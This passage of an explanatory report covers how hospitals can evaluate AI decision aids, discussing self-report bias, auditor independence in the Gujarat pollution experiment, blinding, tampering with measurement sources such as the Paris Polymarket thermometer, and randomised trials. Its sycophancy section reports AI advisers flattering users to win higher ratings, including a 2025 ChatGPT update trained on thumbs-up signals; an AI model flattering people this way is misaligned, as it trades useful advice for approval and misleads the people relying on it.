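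Knowing the expected answer may also explain why METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value from AI than any other group it examined in its survey. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about the 2025 trial and corrected for their own optimism. But it also considers that they may have corrected too far, or that their tasks gave AI less opportunity to help. Employees might also hesitate to report large gains when their organisation is known for finding that people exaggerate them. The survey cannot separate these explanations, so the lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate.

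### Advisers that please the people who rate them

An AI adviser can raise its own rating by telling people what they want to hear. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 1,604 people, reported in the 2025 paper *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Participants considered disputes between people, including real ones from their own lives, and received either flattering or more balanced AI responses. The flattered participants became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the responses higher for quality, trusted the system more and were more willing to use it again.

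The experiments show that flattery can raise the ratings people give to advice even though it makes the advice less useful, since someone who asks for advice after an argument usually needs to hear about their own part in it. The experiments cannot show that the flattered participants were wrong about their disputes, because a personal dispute has no official right answer.

Scott Carrell and James West found a comparable result for human teachers, using an independent record of how students did afterwards. They studied the US Air Force Academy, which assigned students to professors at random and gave them all the same exams. Professors whose students did well in the introductory course got better evaluations, but their students tended to do worse in later, more advanced courses. Students could tell whether a course had gone well for them, but they couldn't yet know how well it had prepared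 them for the next one.

The damage can grow if developers use the ratings to train the adviser. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to the model behind ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it flattered users excessively. The company later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had helped weaken another signal that had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the new version was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead, partly because users in a small trial seemed to like it.

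A flattering tool would learn to recommend whatever the intake nurse already seemed to favour. If the nurse's first impression is right for 850 of 1,000 patients, a tool that always echoes it will leave the nurse with 850 right decisions. The agreement rate will be 100%, and the nurse will probably feel more confident and rate the tool highly. A blunter tool that is right for 900 patients, but often contradicts the nurse, could score worse on agreement, confidence and rating. As a partial safeguard, the nurse can record a first impression that the tool has no access to. The hospital can then check how often the tool changes the nurse's mind, and whether patients do better when it does.

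### What only the person can report

Self-reports are still necessary despite these problems. No instrument can replace a patient's own account of whether they are in less pain. Seers and colleagues (2018) reviewed 80 studies that compared patients' ratings of their pain with those of health professionals, and in nearly four out of five the professionals gave lower ratings. Saying that the professionals underestimated the pain assumes that the patients were right. Doctors generally make that assumption because they have nothing better to compare a patient's report with.

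Such reports can also lead to better care. In a trial at a New York cancer centre, Ethan Basch and colleagues randomly assigned 766 patients with advanced cancer either to usual care or to report their symptoms regularly through a website, which alerted nurses when a symptom was severe or getting worse. Patients who reported their symptoms lived for a median of 31.2 months, compared with 26.0 months for those who received usual care. They had good reason to report accurately, because honest answers brought them help and nobody was using the answers to judge them. Basch's team also judged the reporting system by survival, which does not depend on anyone's opinion.

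Self-reports are useful for measuring satisfaction when that is what the organisation wants to know. A nurse is the best source on whether a tool is irritating, and a hospital has good reason to care, because irritated nurses may leave. But the hospital would be wrong to treat the nurse's answer as evidence that the tool makes better recommendations.

The case for self-reports is weaker when measuring understanding. Only the nurse knows whether an explanation from the tool felt clear, but an explanation can feel clear to someone who hasn't understood it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to explain how these worked. After trying, people lowered their ratings. A hospital that wants to know whether nurses understand a recommendation can ask them to explain it, or to predict what the tool would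 recommend if one detail of the case changed.

### Wording, timing and confidentiality

People's reports are more reliable when they are asked about something they have observed. A hospital can then work out the effect of AI by comparing nurses' answers from different cases, instead of asking each nurse to estimate it.

| A question that invites a guess | A better question | What it avoids |
|---|---|---|
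| How much time does the tool save you? | How many minutes did you spend on this patient? | Imagining the same case without AI |
| Is the tool helpful? | For which patients this week did the tool change your decision? | A general impression, and a claim nobody can check |
| How much more productive are you? | Which work did you finish this month that your ward needed? | Counting fast work that has little value |
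| Do you understand the tool's advice? | Why did it recommend admission for this patient? | Mistaking familiarity for understanding |

Short surveys help too. Many participants in METR's survey complained of fatigue, and METR removed 10 of the original 359 respondents because their answers contained too many inconsistencies or impossibilities. METR also proposes surveying the same people again. Its respondents said that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. Comparing that prediction with their 2027 answers would show whether their answers are consistent over time, but not whether they are true.

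The timing of a self-report matters because memory is selective. Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Daniel Kahneman studied 682 patients having a colonoscopy, a bowel examination with a flexible tube. For a random half, the doctor left the tip of the tube in place for up to three extra minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than the earlier part. These patients remembered the whole procedure as about 10% less unpleasant than the others did, even though the extra minutes had added discomfort. A nurse asked about the tool at the end of a month may similarly remember mostly the worst case and the last few days. A brief entry after each patient, or after a random sample of patients, would be more representative. The nurse should also make the entry before seeing any score or learning how the patient fared, since either could bias the answer.

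Confidentiality matters most when an honest answer could embarrass or harm the person giving it. Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau asked graduates of an American university about matters such as failing grades, and compared their answers with university records. The graduates were more willing to admit such things, and more accurate, in an online questionnaire than with a telephone interviewer. Similarly, a nurse is more likely to be frank with an outside researcher who reports only group results than with the manager who bought the tool.

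If a promise of confidentiality is not enough, randomised response can protect people even from the researcher. The statistician Stanley Warner introduced the idea in 1965. In one version, each nurse secretly tosses a coin before answering the question "Did you relabel any return as a planned review this month?" Those who get heads say yes whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly. Nobody can tell what a particular yes means, but if π is the true share of nurses who relabelled a return, the expected share of yes answers is

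½ + ½π

Suppose 120 of 200 nurses say yes. That share is 0.6, so π is about 0.2, or 20%. The coin flip protects the nurses but makes the estimate less precise. The plausible range is roughly 6% to 34%, compared with 14% to 26% if all 200 had answered the question directly and honestly. The method also depends on nurses trusting that the coin flip protects them and following the instructions. Some who get heads may still say no because they don't want to appear to confess.

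If answers are completely anonymous, however, the hospital can't compare them with patients' records. As a compromise, an outside body could hold the key that links names to answers. It could then check a sample against the records and tell the hospital how accurate the answers were overall, without revealing what any nurse said.

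## Making the outcome record independent

Checking nurses' answers against patients' records helps only if the records are reliable, and people write and grade those too. A hospital that wants a trustworthy outcome record has to decide who employs the assessor, how often somebody repeats the assessor's work, and how much the assessor knows about each case. It also has to consider who else might want to change the record, because people may tamper with even a public thermometer once money depends on the reading.

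### Who chooses and pays the assessor

In many industries, the company being inspected hires the inspector. A factory pays the firm that certifies its emissions, and a company that wants to borrow pays the agency that rates its bonds. An auditor may lose a client by reporting bad news, and a reputation for leniency will attract new ones.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of this problem in credit ratings. John Griffin and Dragon Tang compared two teams inside one agency and found that the team monitoring existing ratings judged more accurately than the team closer to the business side. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the rated companies. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies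 had more business to lose.

An AI supplier that offers to fund an evaluation of its own tool puts the reviewer in a similar position. It is often unclear whether a returning patient's problem is related to their first visit, and a reviewer who hopes for more work from the supplier can settle every doubtful case in the supplier's favor. The reviewer could, without lying, rule that 14 of the intake nurse's returning patients had unrelated problems.

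### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in its smoke and waste water, and reports to the state regulator. Among other safeguards, an audit firm can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements.

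Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to hire private auditors. They randomly chose 233 of these for a set of reforms:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on 20% of the auditors' plant readings. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days later.
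- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges were not allowed to audit these plants themselves, so they weren't competing with the auditors they checked. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of plants under the usual system, where the auditors did not know anyone might check their work. The table compares the auditors' readings with the colleges'. The last column is derived from the paper's estimates.

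| Plants | Who took the reading | Readings of smoke particles just below the limit (75–100% of it) | Readings of all pollutants within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual system | Auditor | 73% | 85% |
| Usual system | Back-check | 19% | 56% |
| Reformed system | Auditor | 39% | 67% |
| Reformed system | Back-check | 14% | 62% |

Under the usual system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The reforms cut that share by about 80%, though some readings still bunched just below the limit.

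Without the back-checks, the bunching could have been innocent. Plants might have cleaned their smoke just enough to pass, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level most plants could barely meet. But the colleges' readings would then have clustered just below the limit too, and they did not. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Inventing a figure that just passes is cheaper than taking a real reading, even at a very clean plant, so the usual system hid good results as well as bad ones.

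Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the reforms, so better auditors do not explain the change.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions independently and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the reforms than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was small and uncertain. The overall effect was partly due to extremely high readings at a few comparison plants, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

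The share of plants within the limits barely changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, many of which probably remained above the limit. This is consistent with the regulator's enforcement, which made accurate reports matter most to the worst polluters. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

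### What the reforms did separately

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, lenient auditors would still win more business, even with back-checks. If a central fund paid auditors well but nobody checked their work, they could keep the money and invent the readings. Random assignment would also achieve little if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

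Weaker evidence supports the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no such jump at other plants. Auditors probably became more honest then, but every auditor in the reformed system became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so something else that changed with the new year could have contributed.

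As the paper describes it, the bonus formula averaged the gaps between auditors' readings and back-checks across pollutants, so a reading that was too high could cancel one that was too low. An auditor could in principle have hidden a serious violation in one pollutant by overstating another. A hospital that paid reviewers for accuracy could avoid this by averaging the sizes of the gaps, regardless of direction.

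*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for one of the project's funders, also gives early results from a separate test of more frequent government inspections. Inspectors increased their visits from about two a year to four and cited more plants for violations. Pollution did not clearly fall, though the estimate does not rule out a modest benefit. The researchers think too many steps still separated inspection from punishment.

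The audit reforms cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively estimate the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They warn that two years may be too short to show how the system would change over time, since back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors.

A group of hospitals could copy most of this design. A regional body could keep a list of reviewers, assign them to cases at random and pay them a flat fee from a fund that every hospital and supplier contributes to. Other reviewers could then regrade one case in five without seeing the original grade.

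### Audit deterrence

A back-check can discourage false reports even in cases that nobody checks. Suppose a person gains G from a false report, and a check detects it with probability p and leads to a penalty F. The average penalty is pF, so for someone who cares only about money, misreporting pays when

G > pF

To deter it, the penalty has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection (G/p). If the gain is 200 and the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty must be above 4,000.

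| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter a gain of 200 |
|---|---|
| 1% | More than 20,000 |
| 5% | More than 4,000 |
| 20% | More than 1,000 |
| 50% | More than 400 |

These figures assume that people keep the gain when they are caught. If they have to give it back, the necessary penalty at 5% falls to 3,800. The chance of detection is also lower than the share of cases checked, because some checks miss the problem. A hospital that checks 5% of records but recognises only half of the false ones it checks would need a penalty above 8,000.

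In theory, a hospital could save money by using large penalties instead of frequent checks, but large penalties are hard on people who make honest mistakes. Suppose the nurse enters 35 returns a month, and 2% of honest entries would look false to a checker. With 5% checks and a £4,000 fine, an honest nurse would pay an average of £140 a month, as one ruinous fine every two or three years. With 20% checks and a £1,000 fine, the average would be the same, but the nurse would be fined about every seven months. Both schemes unfairly fine an honest nurse. The hospital could instead wait for a pattern of errors before penalising anyone, or use the checks to set the overall rate of pay, as Gujarat did. An auditor there who dropped from the most accurate half to the least accurate quarter lost 17,500 rupees on every audit, including those that nobody had back-checked.

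Field studies broadly support the idea that pay and checking work together. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky studied what hospitals in Buenos Aires paid for supplies during a crackdown on corruption. According to Duflo and colleagues' summary, higher wages for purchasing staff reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely. In Indonesia, Benjamin Olken compared village road projects that had the usual 4% chance of a government audit with projects that were certain to be audited. Guaranteed audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, but a good deal of money still disappeared. Even when an audit is certain, the average penalty is small if audits seldom lead to punishment.

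People can respond only to a risk they know about. In Gujarat, auditors in the usual system reported more accurately after one of their plants had received a surprise back-check, apparently because they realised that checks were possible in that system too. This evidence is tentative, but it suggests that a hospital should announce how often it checks cases and keep its choice of cases secret until the check takes place. When English emergency departments knew the dates on which the government would measure waits, they brought in extra staff for that period.

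### Blinding the assessor

An assessor with no financial interest in the result may still expect the AI tool to help, or resent it, and may judge ambiguous cases accordingly. Blinding means hiding from the assessor which decisions were made with AI advice, or who made them. Medical researchers have used blinding for decades, but two large studies disagree about how much it matters.

In 2012 Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed 21 trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcomes, mostly subjective ones such as how well a patient was functioning. On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit of the treatment by 36%, measured in odds. If 20% of patients did badly with or without the treatment, a bias of that size would make it seem that only about 14% of treated patients did badly. The two sets of assessors agreed about most patients,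 so a few biased judgements were enough to distort the result.

The MetaBLIND study, which Helene Moustgaard and colleagues published in 2020, was much larger. It used 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses, which combine earlier trials of the same question. Within each meta-analysis, it compared trials that had blinded people with trials that had not. For subjective outcomes judged by an observer, trials with unblinded assessors found almost exactly the same average effect as those with blinded assessors.

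The difference in method probably explains part of the disagreement. Hróbjartsson's team compared two judgements of the same patients, so little could differ between the judgements except what the assessors knew. MetaBLIND compared different trials, which also varied in their patients, treatments and general quality, and this variation could have hidden a bias. Published reports are often vague about who knew which treatment patients received, so some trials may have been put in the wrong group, which would make the two groups look more alike. But researchers who use two sets of assessors may expect bias to be a serious problem in their trial, so the 21 trials Hróbjartsson's team studied may not be typical.

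The results also conflict less than their averages do, because their plausible ranges overlap. The range ran from an exaggeration of 4% to one of 57% in the 2012 review, and from an exaggeration of 14% to an understatement of 18% in MetaBLIND. An exaggeration of between 4% and 14% would fit both, and could easily be as large as the true benefit of an AI adviser. MetaBLIND recommended that trials continue to use blinding. Blinding matters most for judgements such as whether an admission was necessary, and very little for whether the patient died.

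### Removing traces of AI advice from a case file

Deleting the tool's recommendation from a file does not make the assessor blind, because other entries may reveal that the nurse used it.

| Trace | What the hospital can do |
|---|---|
| The tool's name, risk score or recommendation | Delete those fields, and search the free text for the name and its usual phrases |
| Wording that the nurse pasted from the tool | Copy the medical facts onto a standard form and withhold the original note |
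| A box for explaining an override | Remove the box from every file, including files where it was empty |
| A date after the tool's launch | Replace dates with the number of days since the first visit |
| The name of a nurse or ward known to use the tool | Replace it with a random number |

Someone who does not grade the cases should prepare the files, and should treat those with and without AI advice the same way. A blank space where the risk score used to be reveals that the case had AI advice, just as the score would. The preparer should also mix the two kinds of file so that the assessor doesn't receive them in separate batches.

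Heavy editing may remove facts the assessor needs. A standard form might omit a nurse's remark that the patient lived alone, although that could justify an admission. One solution is to use two assessors. The first decides only whether the patient came back seriously ill, which requires the records of the later visit but not the nurse's notes. The second judges whether the original decision was reasonable.

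The hospital can test the blinding by asking assessors to guess which files involved AI advice. Suppose they guess for 200 files, half of each kind, and get 116 right. That is 58%, with a plausible range of about 51% to 65%, so they are probably doing slightly better than chance. Asking what they based their guesses on will help the preparer remove those clues from the form. Assessors should guess before they see how the patient fared. Otherwise, an assessor who believes that AI helps may guess that it was used for the patients who did well. If the tool really works, those guesses will be right more often than chance, even when the files contain no trace of AI.

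A correct guess about whether AI was used does no harm unless it changes the grade. To measure this effect, the hospital could add a false label, "AI-assisted" or "not AI-assisted", to a random selection of practice files that don't count towards anyone's score. If the same kind of case averages 3.6 out of 5 with one label and 3.2 with the other, the assessors' beliefs about AI use change the grade by 0.4 points. The assessors should agree in advance that some practice files may contain misleading information. The same test would work on an AI system that grades cases, since it can also pick up traces of AI use.

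### Automatic instruments

When a machine records the outcome directly, the record doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of AI or wish to please a client. The best evidence that automation can remove a human distortion comes from air pollution monitoring in China, where local officials had an interest in reporting clean air and could influence the stations that measured it. During the 2010s, the central government replaced these arrangements with automatic monitors that sent their readings directly to a national system.

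Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2022) compared reported pollution just before and after each city switched to new instruments. Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. Satellite measurements showed no matching jump in haze, so the earlier figures had probably been too low. The gap was larger in poorer and more polluted cities, which is easier to explain by false reporting than by new instruments reading higher than old ones. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after the switch, which suggests that the old figures had misled people about the need to protect themselves.

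Some records of this kind already exist in health care. An ambulance's satellite log shows when it reached the hospital, even if staff start the official clock later. Pharmacies record which medicines patients collect, and insurers or national health services record visits to other hospitals. These records are useful because they are kept for other purposes and cover patients who never come back to the nurse. But they contain only what the system was built to record, and a payment record may already contain upcoding when the evaluator gets it.

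Automation also moves the opportunity for tampering from the person who records the number to anyone who can reach the machine. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an, China, blocked the air inlets of automatic monitors with cotton yarn to lower the readings, and a court later sent several of them to prison.

### The Paris airport thermometer

Prediction markets can give strangers a large stake in an outside record. On these websites, people bet on future events, and the website settles each bet using a source named in its rules. Any rule that pays people for forecasts needs such a source. On Polymarket, one of the largest of these sites, bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris depended on a single thermometer at Charles de Gaulle Airport. The thermometer belonged to Météo-France, the national weather service, which had no part in the betting.

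On the evening of 6 April 2026, the reading on the Paris thermometer suddenly rose by about 4°C. On 15 April it rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while humidity fell sharply, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. The Greek newspaper report *Polymarket* (ΤΑ ΝΕΑ, 2026) adds that no neighbouring station recorded anything similar. On each day, somebody had bet on a result that seemed nearly impossible. CzechCrunch's *Sázkaři na Polymarketu zřejmě vzali fén a zmanipulovali pařížský teploměr*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that a stake of less than $30 won almost $14,000 on 6 April and a stake of $119 won more than $21,000 on 15 April.

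*France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data system, citing physical findings on the instrument as well as the readings. Weather enthusiasts suspected a battery-powered hairdryer, but nobody had confirmed the cause. According to Clubic's *L'arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026), the thermometer stood beside a public road behind a one-metre-high fence, with no camera pointing at it. The police had made no arrests when the Clubic article appeared in late April.

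The maximum punishment under French law is seven years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The reported winnings were around €30,000, so the fine alone would deter a person who cared only about money if the chance of paying it were above 10%. The threat of prison should deter many people even if the chance were much lower, but only if they think the police could identify them, and Polymarket does not verify the identity of most of its international users.

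Outsiders noticed the spikes because they were already watching the data. Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, flagged both, although some suspected a faulty sensor or an evening storm after the first. The meteorologist Ruben Hallali, whose company certifies weather insurance for clients at the airport, also reported the anomaly. Outsiders would rarely be watching a hospital's outcome data, and a single strange month would be just as easy to explain away.

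On 19 April Polymarket switched its Paris contracts to a thermometer at Le Bourget, a smaller airport, but the bets still depended on one instrument. Polymarket did not reverse the payouts, ΤΑ ΝΕΑ reports. In July the French gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block access to Polymarket, as Mamudi (2026) reports in *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*.

### Threats to a journalist

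A human source faces more direct pressure. On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside the city of Beit Shemesh. He did not know that people had bet more than $14 million on Polymarket on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Under the rules, an intercepted missile would not count, so people who had bet against a strike wanted Fabian to write that falling debris had caused the explosion.

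Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, describes how the pressure to change his report grew. It began with polite emails asking for a correction. Somebody then circulated a forged email in which Fabian appeared to agree to one. An acquaintance of another journalist offered that journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to change the report. Finally, a man sent Fabian death threats with deadlines, mentioned his parents and siblings, and claimed the report would cost the gamblers $900,000.

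The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Fabian considered revising the article but stood by it and went to the police, who were investigating when he published his account on 16 March. Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved and would pass their details to the authorities. The bet was still in dispute at that point. Holders of a digital token would make the final decision by vote, according to Protos' *Polymarket users try manipulate Israeli journalist with death threats, report*.

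Fabian met every condition for independent scoring. Neither the gamblers nor Polymarket employed him, and he had nothing to gain from either result. He was still vulnerable because everyone could see that his report mattered and knew how to reach him. Reviewers who grade AI-assisted decisions are unlikely to receive death threats, but a supplier or a senior doctor might well call one about a disappointing grade. Hospitals can keep reviewers' names from the people they grade and require disputes to go through an office that logs them.

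### Using several sources

Suppose three weather stations near Paris read 18, 18 and 22°C, and somebody has heated the one that reads 22. A contract tied to that station settles at 22. The average of the three is 19.3, so the tampering has some effect. The median, the middle value when they are in order, is 18. To change the median, the attacker would have to tamper with a second station. With five stations, the attacker would have to tamper with three.

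This protection depends on the sources being separate. One of the people who pressed Fabian pointed out that another news site was already quoting his report. A reader who saw the strike reported in both places might have counted two sources, though the information came from one reporter. Hospital data often have the same problem, because a regional register and an insurer may both copy the hospital's own discharge codes.

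Copying between records can make their majority much less accurate. Suppose three separate records each have a 5% chance of misstating whether a patient returned. If their errors are unrelated, the majority will be wrong in only about 0.7% of cases. If two of the three copy the same file, the majority will always match that file and will be wrong in 5% of cases, the same rate as if the hospital had used that file alone.

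Taking the median can also discard an accurate figure. A local storm might cool only one station, or only one register might include private clinics. When sources disagree by more than usual, someone should find out why before the score is final. The hospital should write down in advance how large a gap triggers an inquiry, so that nobody can demand one only when they dislike the result.

### Averaging over time

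A measure that depends on a single moment is easy to manipulate. Some betting contracts last only five minutes and pay out according to whether the price of Bitcoin has risen. Suppose the price starts at $100,000 and is $99,990 just before the end. A trader with a large bet on a rise could buy enough Bitcoin to raise the price by a little over $10 for the final second. If the contract used the average price over the last 60 seconds instead, a one-second rise would have to be more than $600 to have the same effect. The trader could hold a smaller rise for longer, but would have to keep buying from everyone willing to sell at that price.

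To limit manipulation, Polymarket adopted this kind of time-weighted average in August 2026 for contracts on seven cryptocurrencies (Carter, 2026, *Polymarket ajuste la résolution des marchés de crypto-monnaies pour contrer la manipulation*).

The Paris bets used the day's maximum temperature, which is especially easy to distort because a single high reading determines it. If an attacker heats a thermometer from 18 to 22°C for 12 minutes, the maximum becomes 22°C, but the average for that hour rises only to 18.8°C. But averaging doesn't remove steady distortion, such as a nurse's habit of relabelling returns.

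### Sources that people cannot target in advance

Tampering requires knowing which record will count. Keeping the source secret is a weak defence, as Hardt and colleagues argued about rules in general, and it gives the people being judged no way to challenge a mistake. A hospital can instead publish the method and choose the source at random. For example, it could list ten stations beforehand, draw three at random after the day is over, and use their median. Tampering with one station could not move the median far, and tampering with two would succeed only if the draw included both, which happens 6.7% of the time.

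The people who produce a record may also be more reliable when they don't know what depends on it. A clerk who enters hospital visits for a regional register has no reason to favour an AI tool they have never heard of. Campbell trusted the Chicago census for much the same reason. This protection weakens as more organisations use the register to decide pay or contracts, because hospitals will then take an interest in how the clerks work. The register's managers have to know about the arrangement, since they must approve the use of patients' data, but the clerks don't need to know which nurses or tools their entries will be used to judge.

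## Comparing decisions made with and without AI advice

A hospital can misjudge its AI adviser even if the clerks who keep the regional register make no mistakes. The intake nurse decides which patients go home, and only those patients can return. Results may also improve for reasons unrelated to the tool, such as a mild winter or two extra doctors. The hospital therefore has to decide which patients to count and what to compare them with.

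### Selective labels

In an ordinary month the nurse sends 700 of 1,000 patients home, and 35 of them (5%) come back within seven days. Suppose the nurse starts to admit the 100 riskiest of those 700, who would have accounted for 23 of the returns. Now only 12 of the 600 patients sent home return, or 2%. The nurse has become more cautious but no better at telling who is ill. Of the 100 extra beds, 77 went to people who would not have come back.

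If an evaluator looks only at the patients sent home, the nurse's decisions determine which patients the evaluation includes. This is the problem of selective labels.

The hospital can avoid this by counting harm and bed use among all 1,000 arrivals, a number the nurse's decisions don't change. Suppose that 10 of the 35 returning patients come back seriously ill, that 6 of those 10 are among the 100 riskiest, and that admission would have prevented their decline. Suppose also that 3% of admitted patients are harmed in hospital, for example by an infection or a fall. The table adds a month of real improvement, in which the nurse admits all 10 of the seriously ill patients and safely sends home 10 others who did not need a bed.

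| Month | Beds used | Return rate among those sent home | Returned seriously ill | Harmed in hospital | Harmed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 300 | 5.0% | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| More cautious | 400 | 2.0% | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Better judgement | 300 | 3.6% | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The cautious month has the best return rate of the three. But counting everyone shows that caution prevented three cases of harm and used 100 extra beds, while better judgement prevented ten without using extra beds. The hospital needs to count both harm and beds, because a nurse judged only on harm could admit too many patients, and one judged only on beds could send sick people home. It should also count patients from when they register at the desk, so that those the nurse steers to a colleague stay in the total.

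The hospital still can't tell from these totals whether any particular admission was necessary. To learn that, it would have to randomise the decision itself for some borderline patients, which is harder to justify than randomising the advice.

### Randomising access to the advice

If a hospital compares nurses' decisions from the months before and after an AI tool arrives, it can't separate the tool's effect from everything else that changed. Comparing nurses who chose to use the tool with those who did not has a similar problem, because the nurses who volunteer differ from those who don't. Randomly assigning the tool's advice avoids both problems, because the groups with and without it then differ only by chance. A hospital can run this comparison even where the law requires a human to decide, since the nurse still makes every decision.

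The hospital can randomise by case, by person or by site:

| What the hospital randomises | Who gets the advice | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Every nurse, for a random half of patients | A nurse applies lessons from advised cases to the others, or steers patients after guessing which will get advice |
| People | A random half of nurses, for all their patients | Nurses share tips, and sceptical or enthusiastic nurses may refuse to take part |
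| Sites | Everyone at a random half of hospitals | There may be too few hospitals for chance differences to even out, and staff may move between them |

Contamination occurs when the advice affects people in the comparison group. It usually makes a tool look less useful than it is, because both groups benefit from the advice. But it can also make the tool look more useful than it is. If the advice leads nurses to admit more patients in the morning, fewer beds will be left in the afternoon for patients assessed without it, and their results may get worse. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, suggest randomising whole sites when staff influence one another or compete for the same beds.

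Randomising larger units makes a trial less precise. Patients of the same nurse tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information than a patient of a new nurse would. If each nurse sees m patients, and ρ measures how alike their results are (0 for no more alike than strangers, 1 for identical), the trial needs more patients by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 500 patients per nurse and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is about 6, so a trial of 20 nurses and 10,000 patients would be about as informative as one that randomised 1,670 patients individually.

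### Keeping to the original assignment

People do not always use the advice they are assigned. Comparing cases by whether people used the advice undoes the random assignment.

Suppose a useless tool is available for 500 patients and unavailable for another 500, and 25 patients in each group come to harm. On busy nights, nurses don't have time to open the tool for 100 of the patients assigned to it. These patients are sicker than average, and 15 of them come to harm.

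| Comparison | With advice | Without advice |
|---|---|---|
| By original assignment | 25 of 500 (5.0%) | 25 of 500 (5.0%) |
| By whether the nurse opened the tool | 10 of 400 (2.5%) | 40 of 600 (6.7%) |
| Leaving out the 100 unopened cases | 10 of 400 (2.5%) | 25 of 500 (5.0%) |

In both of the lower rows, the tool appears to prevent at least half of all harm, although it has no effect. Only the first comparison is fair, because people were assigned to its groups at random.

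Analysis by original assignment estimates the effect of making the tool available, including the times when nobody opens it. That is often what a buyer needs to know. If the hospital also wants the effect of using the advice, it can divide this estimate by the difference in use between the groups with and without access. For example, if access reduces harm by one percentage point and nurses open the tool for 80% of patients, the effect for those patients is about 1.25 points, assuming access doesn't affect the other patients.

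### How advice changes with use

A nurse may treat an AI tool's hundredth recommendation differently from its first. Over time, the nurse might learn when the tool tends to be wrong, stop checking its advice, or start ignoring it after too many false alarms. The nurse's unaided decisions may change as well.

Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects, which the hospital could measure after, say, three months. In this invented example, the nurse would get 850 of 1,000 decisions right without ever having seen the tool.

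| Effect | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Seeing advice for the first time, against never seeing it | 870 − 850 = +20 |
| Habituation | Having had advice all along, against seeing it for the first time | 890 − 870 = +20 |
| Global | Having had advice all along, against never seeing it | 890 − 850 = +40 |
| Skilling | Losing the advice after long use, against never seeing it | 835 − 850 = −15 |

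The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. If the immediate effect is harmful but habituation is helpful, training may be enough to fix the problem. If the tool helps at first but helps less later, the hospital should find out whether nurses have come to trust it too much or too little.

A negative skilling effect means people have become worse at working without AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported a possible case in 2025, in Polish clinics that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The comparison was not randomised, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may account for some of the drop.

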